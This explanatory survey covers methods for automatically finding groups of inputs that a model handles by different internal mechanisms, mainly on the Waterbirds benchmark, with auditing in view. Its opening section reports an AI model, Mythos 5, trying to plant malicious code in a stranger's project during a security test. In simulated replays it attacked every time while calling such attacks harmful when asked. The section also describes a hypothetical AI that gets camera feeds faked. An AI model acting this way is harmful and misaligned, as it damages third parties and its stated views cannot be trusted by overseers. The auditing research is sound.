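# Automatically finding groups of inputs that a model handles by different mechanisms

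## What a mechanism group is and why an auditor would want one

A machine-learning model can give the same answer to two inputs for different reasons. An image classifier may label one duck "waterbird" because of its bill and another because of the lake behind it. A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a model reaches its output on a given input, and a *mechanism group* is a set of inputs that one model handles by the same mechanism. Researchers have built methods that try to find these groups automatically, without anyone listing the mechanisms beforehand.

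Auditors, who have to judge whether a model is safe to deploy, have the most obvious use for sorting inputs this way. An auditor usually starts with test inputs and the model's outputs. Correct outputs look the same whichever mechanism produced them, and the difference shows only when conditions change and one of the mechanisms stops working. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the computations inside neural networks, collects older cases of this kind. Some image models recognised elephants by their hide rather than their shape, and others identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

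The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes a more worrying version in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Suppose an AI system picks actions by predicting what a set of cameras will show afterwards. It may predict a reassuring picture because the action makes things go well or because the action leads somebody to fake the camera feed, and the two predictions can be identical. This worry motivates mechanistic anomaly detection, a research programme which aims, as described on the podcast AXRP (2023), for some guarantee that a model uses the same kinds of mechanism in deployment as in training.

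The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project during a security test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the episode. To learn why the model did this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, replayed the episode in simulation from an edited summary of the model's earlier work. Even with 16 added signs that the target was a real person, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, although it usually said the attack would do harm when asked directly. Asking the model was therefore no substitute for changing something and running it again. The investigators could study this one episode by hand, but an audit may cover many thousands of inputs, which have to be sorted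 automatically.

### The A-or-B program

A simple example of a system with two mechanisms is a program that outputs 1 if check A or check B passes, and 0 otherwise. Suppose A checks whether a number is even and B checks whether it is above 100. We can find out which check was responsible for an output by forcing one of them to return "no" and running the program again.

| Input | Even? (A) | Above 100? (B) | Output | Output with A disabled | Output with B disabled |
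|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disabling check A changes the output for 8 and disabling check B does not, so 8 goes through A. The reverse holds for 101. For 200, disabling either check has no effect, and someone could misread the table as showing that neither check caused the output.

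Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that it biases interpretability research in a predictable direction. Most causal tests on neural networks use a counterfactual definition of cause, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. When two causes are each enough to produce the effect, such a test misses both. Disabling A and B together reduces the output for 200 to 0, so testing pairs would find them here. But a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and more than two components may be redundant.

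The right group for 200 depends on how the program is written. If the program runs A first and stops on a "yes", B never runs on 200, so 200 belongs with 8. If the program always runs both checks and then combines them, 200 belongs in a third group. Both versions give the same output on every number and the same table above, so an auditor can tell them apart only by looking at which parts were active during the run. Mechanism groups are facts about one model's internals. A method that puts every input into exactly one of two groups will sometimes be wrong, however good its signal is.

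Real networks can also use more than one mechanism for what looks like a single skill. Mueller discusses a circuit (a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour) that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit explained why the model continues a numbered list "1, 2, 3" with "4". It combined two mechanisms, one that promotes the next item in any ordered list and another that copies elements from lists earlier in the same text. Unlike the toy program's two checks, which are named and easy to see, a network's mechanisms have no marked boundaries, and it is an open question whether an efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart always exists.

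### Waterbirds

Researchers have tried many of these methods on the same set of bird pictures, called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study models that rely on a picture's background. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans or lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo or broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), which describes a later sorting method, gives the picture counts.

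| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

That makes 4,795 pictures. A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of them right, or 95%. The background is therefore a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Its link to the label is a *spurious correlation*, which may not hold in other data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses the same bird example, points out that the correlation is a property of the data and does harm only once a model bases its decisions on it. The survey also notes that what counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the bird would be the spurious feature.

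Sagawa and colleagues deliberately broke the correlation in the validation and test pictures, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The background-only rule scores 50% there. An ordinary network that they trained in 2019 reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, weighted to match the lopsided training set, but only 60.0% on the data group where it did worst. The lowest accuracy on any single group is called the *worst-group accuracy*.

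Waterbirds is small and artificial, and a classifier for it is very different from the systems that auditors now worry about. Researchers still use it as a benchmark, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), because its makers chose the background of every picture and so know what it is. Some of the labels are wrong, though, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a "Corrected Waterbirds", which changes some of the original labels.

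### Data groups, slices and mechanism groups

The four cells of the table are *data groups*, which are sets of examples that share a label and an attribute, regardless of how any model handles them. A *slice* is a coherent set of inputs on which a model has an unusually high error rate. Papers in this area often don't distinguish between data groups, slices and mechanism groups, but the differences matter a good deal for an audit.

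A classifier might answer "waterbird" for each of four pictures. The first shows a mallard on a lake. The answer is right, but pasting the same mallard into a bamboo forest changes it to "landbird", so the original answer depended on the lake. The second shows a gull in front of bamboo. The answer is right despite the background, so it must have come from the bird. The third shows a sparrow over the ocean. The answer is wrong, but moving the sparrow to the forest corrects it. The fourth shows a kingfisher in bamboo, which the dataset counts as a landbird. The answer is wrong even though the background suggests the correct one, presumably because of the bird's long bill.

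Each picture comes from a different data group. Grouping by errors puts the sparrow with the kingfisher, because the classifier gets both wrong. If we group by mechanism instead, the sparrow belongs with the mallard, since the background determined both predictions, and the kingfisher belongs with the gull, since the bird determined both. A search for slices could find the sparrow and others like it, but it would miss the mallard. The mallard is the picture an auditor should want to know about, because the classifier gets it right today for the same reason it gets the sparrow wrong.

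Published results support this. Han and Zou report in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* that an ordinarily trained model reached almost 100% accuracy on the large data groups of Waterbirds and 62.6% on a small one. In the small groups the background always indicates the wrong label, so the model can't have relied on the background alone for the pictures it classified correctly. The most likely explanation for most of the errors is that it followed the background. This one data group therefore holds at least two mechanism groups. Pictures inside a data group also differ in other ways that matter. When the 2025 paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets changed the mix of species within the smallest group, most of the training methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

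The large groups are harder to interpret. The bird and background conflict in only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. They agree in the other 4,555, as in the example of the number 200 above, so a correct answer there gives almost no information about which one the model used. Swapping the background may not settle the question either, if the bird alone would have been enough. A network also adds up evidence by degrees, whereas the toy program has a clean "or", so someone has to choose a threshold for saying that the background decided the answer.

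Much of the literature is about raising worst-group accuracy, which is not the auditor's aim. Because labelling every example by group is expensive, researchers estimate group membership instead, a task known as *group inference*. They usually score the estimate against the data groups. A method can score well on this test and still be poor at finding mechanism groups, because mechanism groups, unlike data groups, vary from model to model.

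### Four tools

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for one input. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each input is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Inputs that the model represents similarly lie close together.

*Clustering* means dividing points into groups so that nearby points share a group. In k-means, a common clustering method, the user picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its assigned points. It repeats the last two steps until little changes. It returns k groups even if the data contain no natural groups.

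During training, a model's *loss* is a penalty for wrong answers. The *gradient* for one input lists how fast the loss on that input would change if each weight in the model increased slightly. If two inputs have gradients that point in nearly the same direction, a small training step that lowers the loss on one will also lower it on the other, which is some evidence that both depend on the same weights. Researchers also take gradients with respect to pixels to see which parts of a picture the output is sensitive to.

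*Ablation* is the equivalent of disabling A in a network. The experimenter overwrites the activity of one component, runs the model again and measures the change in the output. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over ordinary inputs, or its value on a different input, which researchers call patching. In Mueller's example of patching, the experimenter copies one component's activity from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager". The shift from "is" towards "are" measures that component's contribution. Researchers trust zero the least, unless the component normally rests at zero. Swapping the background of a bird picture applies the same logic to the input instead of the inside of the model.

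### The steps the methods share

The methods differ mainly in what they measure. An auditor might have a trained bird classifier and the 4,795 pictures but no record of the backgrounds.

1. Choose a signal. It might be the model's errors, its embeddings, its gradients or the circuit active on each input. It might be an *attribution*, a score for how much an input region or internal component contributed to one output. Or it might be likeness to a *trusted set*, examples on which the auditor believes the model answers for the normal reasons.
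2. Compute the signal for each input. With the last embedding of a ResNet50, the network that Sagawa and colleagues used, that gives 2,048 numbers per picture.
3. Group the inputs, usually by clustering, and decide how many groups to allow.
4. Describe each group. A person or another model looks through examples and proposes what they have in common, say "pictures where the water behind the bird decides the answer".
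5. Test the description causally. If it is right, new backgrounds should flip the answers in this group and leave the answers in a bird-based group mostly alone. Waterbirds comes with exact outlines of the birds, which makes the swap easy. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* did without them in its main experiments, and trained a detector to separate bird from background on 287 rough masks drawn by hand.
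6. Label the inputs with the descriptions that survive.

This is close to the procedure that Sharkey and colleagues set out for reverse engineering a network: break it into parts, describe what the parts do, check the descriptions, and go back to an earlier stage when a check fails. Authors often skip the check. The first four steps can only produce groups that are alike in the chosen signal, and pictures can be alike in an embedding because they are dark or show the same species, even though the model reaches its answers on them by quite different mechanisms. Of the six steps, only the causal test can expose such a mistake, and the problem with the number 200 applies to it too. When the classifier is retrained, the auditor also has to work out the mechanism groups again, whereas every picture keeps its background.

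## Grouping inputs by errors and training losses

Several of the first group-inference methods relied on a model's mistakes. Neural networks tend to learn simple, prominent features before complicated ones (simplicity bias), and a shortcut is often the simplest feature available. A network that has trained only briefly on Waterbirds will mostly have learnt the background, so the pictures it misclassifies should roughly be those where the shortcut fails because the background conflicts with the bird.

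A model that used nothing but the background would misclassify exactly 240 of the 4,795 training pictures: the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Real models are less tidy. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how clean the list will be. Let ρ be the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and ε the share on which the model departs from the shortcut. The fraction of errors that come from examples where the shortcut fails is then

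(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this comes to about 72%. The model gets 235 of the 240 conflicting pictures wrong, along with 91 of the 4,555 matching ones. There are so many matching pictures that errors on just 2% of them make up more than a quarter of the list. The formula also assumes that the model departs from the shortcut equally often in every data group, which turns out to be optimistic.

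### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method based on this idea, meant to raise worst-group accuracy without labelling the training pictures by group.

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Put every training example that it misclassifies into an error set, E.
3. Repeat each example in E λ times in the training data, and leave the others single.
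4. Train a second model on the enlarged data.

The second model therefore minimises

λ · Σ(examples in E) loss + Σ(examples outside E) loss

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training. A large λ heavily penalizes the second model for using any rule that fails on E, and a rule based on the background should fail there often.

Liu and colleagues had the true group labels, so they could check what E contained. They report how over-represented each group was in E, and multiplying these figures by the group counts in Waterbirds gives E's approximate contents.

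| Data group | Training pictures | In the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |

The error set has about 257 pictures. A model that used only the background would get a similar number wrong, 240, but they would be largely different pictures. Only 118 pictures in the error set have a misleading background, which is 46% of the set and 49% of all pictures with misleading backgrounds. More than half of the set are waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that label imbalance causes this. Only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds, so a half-trained model may answer "landbird" too often.

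Anyone reading the list of errors to find out what is wrong with the model will see the pattern in the backgrounds more easily by looking at one class at a time. About 73 landbirds are in the error set, and 69 of them are on water, compared with 5% of landbirds in the training data. Nearly three quarters of all the errors are waterbirds, so a reader who doesn't separate the classes would probably conclude that the model struggles with waterbirds.

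### Searching for the most revealing split

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, started from a more general idea. An *environment* is a part of the data gathered under particular conditions, such as one hospital's X-rays. If a model relies on the right features, its representation of an input should mean the same thing in every environment. Writing Φ(x) for the representation, y for the label and e₁ and e₂ for two environments, the condition is

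E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every h

So among pictures that the model represents in the same way, the share of waterbirds should be the same in every environment. Earlier methods took the environments as given and searched for a model that met this condition. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) instead first holds a model fixed and searches for the environments that most violate the condition.

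The fixed model is called the reference model, and is usually an ordinary one that has learnt the shortcut. Each training example i gets a soft assignment qᵢ(e), the probability that it belongs to environment e. The loss in an environment is a weighted sum,

R(e) = (1/N) · Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · loss(w · Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where w is a dummy multiplier equal to 1. The penalty is the size of the slope of R(e) with respect to w, or in other words how much the loss would change if the model became slightly more or less confident across the board. EIIL adjusts the assignments to make this penalty as large as possible, and then trains a new model on the environments it has found.

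It may not be obvious why this would find a shortcut. Take a two-class model that gives each picture a score s, positive for waterbird and negative for landbird, and let y be +1 or −1. With the usual logarithmic loss, one picture contributes a slope of

−ys / (1 + e^(ys))

Suppose the score is 2 for both a mallard on a lake and a sparrow over the ocean. The mallard's slope is −0.24 because more confidence would lower its loss, while the sparrow's is +1.76 because the model is wrong about it and more confidence would raise its loss. If the two share an environment, their slopes partly cancel. The penalty is largest when one environment has all the negative slopes and the other has all the positive ones, which separates the inputs the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

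EIIL therefore uses much the same signal as Just Train Twice, though its method is more complicated. Creager and colleagues also found this connection. They devised a faster version of EIIL that sorts examples into bins by the reference model's confidence and separates the labels within each bin. On a large collection of online comments, this version's two environments were the examples the reference model got wrong and the ones it got right.

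For the final stage on Waterbirds, they used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when group DRO was given the true groups. The two conflicting data groups mostly ended up in the same environment. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) later reported a less favourable result. It measures how far the share of minority examples differs between the two environments that EIIL infers within a class. The average difference over several datasets was 28.7 percentage points, where a perfect split would give 100.

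### Learning the shortcut from two datasets

Errors are an indirect way to find a shortcut, because a model can be wrong for many reasons. Han and Zou instead trained a small classifier to recognise the shortcut. Their method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), needs a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. This can be the validation pictures, with or without their labels. They developed GIC from their earlier *DISK* (2023), which also compared training and validation data.

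The classifier reads an embedding of the picture and outputs a guess ŝ, which ought to end up meaning "water" or "land" although nobody has told it about backgrounds. Its training maximises

I(y; ŝ) + γ · KL( P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comparison(y | ŝ) )

The first term is the mutual information between the guess and the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. The coefficient γ sets the balance between the terms.

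The shape of the bird's bill would score very well on the first term but close to zero on the second, because a duck's bill indicates a waterbird in both datasets. The background scores well on both terms. In the training pictures, 1,057 of the 1,241 water scenes (85%) contain a waterbird. In the validation pictures, where the correlation is broken, only about a quarter do. Combining the guess with the bird label then gives four groups.

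Han and Zou compared GIC's groups with the true minority groups on four datasets. GIC found over 80% of the minority examples on three datasets and over 60% on the fourth, Waterbirds. It was also more precise than ordinary errors or EIIL's environments on almost every dataset.

About 71% of the Waterbirds pictures that GIC misplaced, judged by the official labels, were water scenes full of branches or greenery, which it classed as land. The rest were mostly land scenes with large blue areas. A bird classifier might well respond to the greenery too. If so, GIC's grouping of those scenes reflects the classifier's mechanism better than the official labels do.

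### Assigning a group to a new picture

Just Train Twice and EIIL group only the training examples. EIIL stores one probability for each example and cannot assign a new picture to a group. The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues instead make the split a permanent part of the classifier.

Training starts with one output node per class and lasts only one to three passes. Each node then splits into an easy child, for the examples that the network got right, and a hard child for the rest. The numbering rule is

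new node = 2 × old node + d

where d is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If landbirds start at node 0 and waterbirds at node 1, the leaves are easy landbird (0), hard landbird (1), easy waterbird (2) and hard waterbird (3). The network next learns to predict the leaf, and the process can repeat to give eight leaves. For a new picture, every leaf computes a score and the highest one determines both the class and the group. No label is needed.

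On the Waterbirds test pictures, the hard landbird leaf contained 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird leaf contained 74.4% of waterbirds on land. The easy leaves contained 92.3% of landbirds on land and 89.5% of waterbirds on water.

Those test pictures have balanced backgrounds, which makes the hard leaves look purer than they would on the training data. At the same rates, the hard landbird leaf would hold 151 of the training set's landbirds on water. But 269 landbirds on land (7.7%) would miss their easy leaf, and if three in five of those ended up in the hard landbird leaf, they would outnumber the landbirds on water that the leaf is supposed to isolate. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this problem for data with severe imbalance.

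### Why higher accuracy does not prove better groups

The published Waterbirds results fit in one table, but the recovery figures are not strictly comparable. Some are for training pictures and others for test pictures, and the ordinary model's accuracy differs by up to 12 points between papers.

| Method | Conflicting pictures recovered | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary model | Worst-group accuracy, with the method |
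|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 88% of waterbirds on land, 37% of landbirds on water | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| EIIL | mostly in one environment, no rate given | 60.3% | 78.7% |
| GIC (with Mixup) | between 60% and 80% | 62.6% | 86.3% |
| Neural classification trees | 74% of waterbirds on land, 82% of landbirds on water | 63.3% | 88.0% |

Two experiments by Liu and colleagues show why the last column isn't evidence for the second. In one, they replaced every picture in the error set with a random picture from the same data group. The new set no longer recorded the first model's errors, yet worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The training method needed a certain mix of data groups and depended little on the particular pictures, which are what an auditor needs.

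In the other experiment, they removed all the waterbirds on water from the list. By the counts above, this raises the share of the list with misleading backgrounds from 46% to about 97%, so the list became a far more accurate record of where the shortcut fails. But worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.

The training method used after grouping also has a large effect. Han and Zou used the same GIC groups with different training methods on Waterbirds and got 80.2% with group DRO and 86.3% with Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures. That 6.1-point difference is larger than the 4.6 points by which GIC's groups beat ordinary errors when both were used with group DRO. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, Mixup did as well with GIC's groups (89.4%) as with the true ones (89.3%), even though GIC had classified many short-haired women as men.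 Han and Zou think this mistake helped, because blending in a short-haired face does more to break the link between blond hair and typically female features.

Neural classification trees gave a similar result on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions. The leaf for hard benign examples captured only 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch. The method still had the highest diagnostic score among the methods Garg and colleagues compared, though by a very small margin.

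### When errors stop marking the shortcut

A large network can memorise its training data. The ordinary model that Creager and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 100% training accuracy, so its error set would have been empty. EIIL would have had no way to separate the examples, because every slope would have had the same sign. Stopping training early avoids this, but choosing when to stop usually requires validation examples with known groups. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) found in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that an earlier error-based approach reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with perfectly timed stopping and 68% without it.

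Their alternative, XRM, uses mistakes on examples that a network has not trained on. Two networks each learn from a random half of the data. When one of them confidently misclassifies an example from the other half, the algorithm may replace that example's label with the wrong answer. With two classes, it does so with probability 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time. These changes push both networks further towards the shortcut. Any example that at least one network gets wrong at the end goes into the second environment. Group DRO then reached 88.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.5% when it used human group labels, so the problem of memorisation can be solved, at least on benchmarks like this one.

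Label noise is harder to deal with. If someone flipped 5% of the Waterbirds labels at random, a background-only model would appear wrong on 228 of the conflicting pictures and on 228 matching pictures with false labels. Half the error set would be unrelated to the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues note that other researchers use confident mistakes on held-out examples to find bad labels.

Noise also affects which feature a model learns. Creager and colleagues studied this with coloured handwritten digits, where colour agreed with the label 85% of the time. With a quarter of the labels flipped, shape agreed only 75% of the time, so the reference model learnt colour. EIIL then reached 68.4% accuracy on test digits with the colours reversed, compared with 13.8% for ordinary training. When they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape became the better predictor and the reference model learnt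 it instead. Ordinary training then worked well, but EIIL failed because it can only expose a shortcut that its reference model has learnt, and that model's remaining errors no longer pointed to colour.

Having several shortcuts at once causes a different problem. If most waterbird pictures also carried a photographer's watermark, a landbird with the watermark on a land background might still be classified correctly because the background outweighs the watermark, and it would never enter the error set. If it were misclassified, the error alone would not show which of the two cues was responsible. A similar problem arose when Garg and colleagues used digits in five colours. The hard leaves contained 83.7% of the digits whose colour didn't fit their class, but each leaf had all four misleading colours in roughly equal amounts.

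That example still has only one shortcut, which takes different values. Too few tests include separate shortcuts. Even *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) considers only one at a time, though it notes that several can be active together.

Finally, a shortcut may never fail in the available data. Without the 240 conflicting pictures, every waterbird would be on water and every landbird on land, and a model that relied entirely on the background would make no errors. GIC can still work if its comparison data include some conflicts. If the comparison data have the same mix as the training data, GIC's second term no longer favours the background over the bird. Han and Zou tried a nearly identical mix on CelebA, and GIC still beat ordinary training, but its results varied more from run to run. They attribute the gain to the network's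 general tendency to learn the shortcut first.

### What an auditor can do with the split

Splitting inputs by error shows where a shortcut failed, but an auditor wants to find every case where the model used it. Most uses of a good shortcut give the right answer, as with the mallard on the lake, so the errors miss them. For a background-only model, the errors include just 5% of the training pictures on which it used the background.

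Errors are still a useful source of hypotheses. An auditor who notices that nearly all the misclassified landbirds are on water has good reason to suspect that the model relies on the background, and can then test this by swapping the backgrounds of pictures that the model classifies correctly. The test can reveal use of the shortcut behind correct answers, where most of it is hidden.

Just Train Twice collects errors from a half-trained model, and XRM collects them from two networks that it has deliberately made worse, so their lists of errors may not describe the finished model that an auditor has to judge.

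Neural classification trees do better here, since the winning leaf is part of the computation that produced the answer. They can also put two correctly classified inputs in different groups. Garg and colleagues' heatmaps for five random pictures per leaf highlighted the water for the easy waterbird leaf and the bird's body for the hard one. This suggests that the leaves use different features, although the sample is small and nobody swapped the backgrounds to check. But the developer has to build the classifier as a tree from the start, so the method cannot sort the inputs of an existing model.

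## Grouping inputs by internal representations and finding high-error slices

A neural classification tree has to be built as a tree from the start, but every trained network computes embeddings, and anyone with access to the model can record them. If two pictures have nearly the same embedding, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both, which makes clusters of embeddings plausible candidates for mechanism groups. (Activation-based anomaly detectors use the same recordings to compare a new input with trusted examples.)

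### Clustering within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) presented an early method of this kind, called GEORGE. It addresses hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled subclasses and the model does badly on some of them. GEORGE has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the class labels.
2. Record its features for each training example and compress them to two dimensions.
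3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
4. Treat the clusters as groups, and train a new model to do well on the worst of them.

Clustering one class at a time is important because a trained classifier's features usually differ most between classes. Clustering all the inputs together would mostly reproduce the labels.

Even within one class, the clusters may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answers. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers. Within one class the first is +1 or −1, the second is +5 or −5, and all four combinations are equally common. The classifier's last layer uses only the first number. K-means with two clusters looks for the split that leaves the smallest average squared distance between the points and their centres:

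- splitting on the first number leaves an average of 5² = 25
- splitting on the second number leaves an average of 1² = 1

K-means therefore splits on the second number, which has no effect on the answer. If that number recorded how bright the photograph was, the auditor would get a dark group and a bright group that the model handles in the same way. Clustering finds whatever varies most in the features, so it can also miss a feature that varies very little but that the model relies on heavily. GEORGE works because shortcuts often vary a lot, but it doesn't check how the later layers use the differences it finds.

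*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches a given model's latent space, the space of its embeddings, for prediction shortcuts, and needs no group labels. It then retrains the model so that its predictions no longer change with those shortcuts. Searching for shortcuts gets closer to what the model relies on than searching for variation does. But the method aims to make the model more robust, and Liu and colleagues' experiments with Just Train Twice showed that a gain in robustness is poor evidence that a method has sorted individual inputs correctly.

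### Clustering with the errors included

Most later work in this area looks for slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice discovery method as one that takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset and returns a set of functions, each of which picks out a subgroup. The method succeeds if, for every true slice on which the model underperforms, one of these functions picks it out with a precision above some threshold. The paper's motivating example is a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Such models have learnt to look for chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

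Domino embeds the inputs with CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several overlapping sources and estimates what each source is like. Each source corresponds to a slice, with its own typical region of the embedding space, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. Because CLIP also embeds text, Domino can describe a slice using phrases whose embeddings lie near it. Only the predictions tie the slices to the classifier, because CLIP's embeddings would be the same whether the classifier relied on the background or ignored it.

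Including the errors helps Domino find failures but makes it less suited to grouping inputs by mechanism. The model handles the mallard on the lake and the sparrow over the ocean by the same mechanism, but their true labels differ, which makes Domino more likely to separate them. Domino can separate the sparrow from the kingfisher only by their embeddings.

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) changes the model before clustering. An ordinary network can memorise the pictures where the shortcut fails, so *FACTS* trains a second network with a heavy penalty on large weights, which restricts it to simple rules. It tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one that makes the network's confidence in the correct label vary most within each class. On one dataset, the gap in training accuracy between pictures that fit the shortcut and pictures that conflict with it was 0.1 points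 for an ordinary network and 23 points for the restricted one.

They then fit a separate mixture model to each class, choosing its parameters to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ pⱼ · P(zᵢ | slice j) · P(bᵢ | slice j)^α

Here pⱼ is the share of examples in slice j, zᵢ is the CLIP embedding of picture i, and bᵢ is the list of the restricted network's class scores for that picture. The exponent α sets how much the scores count relative to the embedding. In place of bᵢ, Domino uses only the predicted class. The full scores that FACTS uses also show how close the network came to predicting another class.

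Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, do without a mixture model. They connect each example to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space and measure how coherent a slice is by counting the connections inside it:

compactness(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ(i, j in S) qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise. A slice can be long and curved and still score well, as long as its members link up. Their algorithm gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

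Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

with a cap on the total weight. The first term favours examples with a high loss and the second favours neighbours. Because it needs only a loss for each example, the method also works outside classification. For a network that finds pedestrians in driving footage, it returned a slice of night scenes.

Among X-rays of healthy patients, it returned a slice made up entirely of side views, on which the model's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 91.0% overall. This is useful to whoever maintains the model, but it doesn't show what the model does differently with side views, or whether the model processes them all the same way.

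### How well the slices match known groups

Researchers usually score these methods with precision-at-10. For each known group, they take the ten highest-ranked members of every slice and find the slice whose ten contain the most members of that group. With G known groups, the score is

(1/G) · Σ(groups g) max(slices j) [members of g among the top ten of slice j] / 10

A score of 1 means that every known group has a slice whose ten leading examples all belong to it.

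Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slice to be found was rare in the training data in some settings, had unusually many wrong labels in others, and broke a correlation in the rest. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On a public set of 886 similar settings, Yu and colleagues' method reached a precision-at-10 of 47% on correlation slices, compared with 36% for Domino. It also scored higher on rare slices (61% to 53%) and on slices with wrong labels (61% to 52%). Its slices were more compact too, but this is weaker evidence of an advantage because compactness is part of what the method maximises.

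FACTS and Domino both scored a perfect 1.0 on Waterbirds. On a harder dataset, with six object classes each photographed mostly in one of six contexts, there were 30 conflicting groups to find, and FACTS scored 0.62 to Domino's 0.27. Yenamandra and colleagues also tested the mixture model in FACTS with parts removed. It scored 0.38 with CLIP embeddings alone, and adding the predicted class made no difference. With only the restricted network's scores, it reached 0.58. Most of the success therefore came from a model's behaviour and little from how the images looked, which is encouraging if the goal is to find groups that reflect a model. However, that model had been deliberately pushed towards the shortcut, as in XRM, and is not the model an auditor needs to judge.

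*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model as the classifier so that the slices reflect how the classifier makes its predictions. The model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Changing a concept and recomputing the class is therefore a causal test of that concept's effect on the prediction.

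1. For each misclassified example, set each concept to absent and then to present, and measure how far the class prediction moves. Keep the concepts with the largest average effect in each class.
2. Cluster the misclassified examples by the model's scores for those concepts. Extra terms in the objective encourage the members of a slice to share both their true and their predicted concepts.
3. Change the concepts again, and describe each slice by those that most affect whether an example belongs to it.

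The score in the first step for concept i, which the model predicts with probability c, is

(1 − c) · KL(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + c · KL(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ)

where ŷ is the predicted distribution over classes and KL is the divergence that GIC also uses. The formula weights each change by the model's own belief. If the model is 99% sure of a concept that is in fact absent, the correction that would fix the answer gets a weight of only 0.01. The score therefore tends to favour concepts about which the model was unsure over those it got confidently wrong.

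Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with four other slice discovery methods and plain k-means. The table gives precision-at-10 for bottleneck models that learnt the concepts first and then the classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
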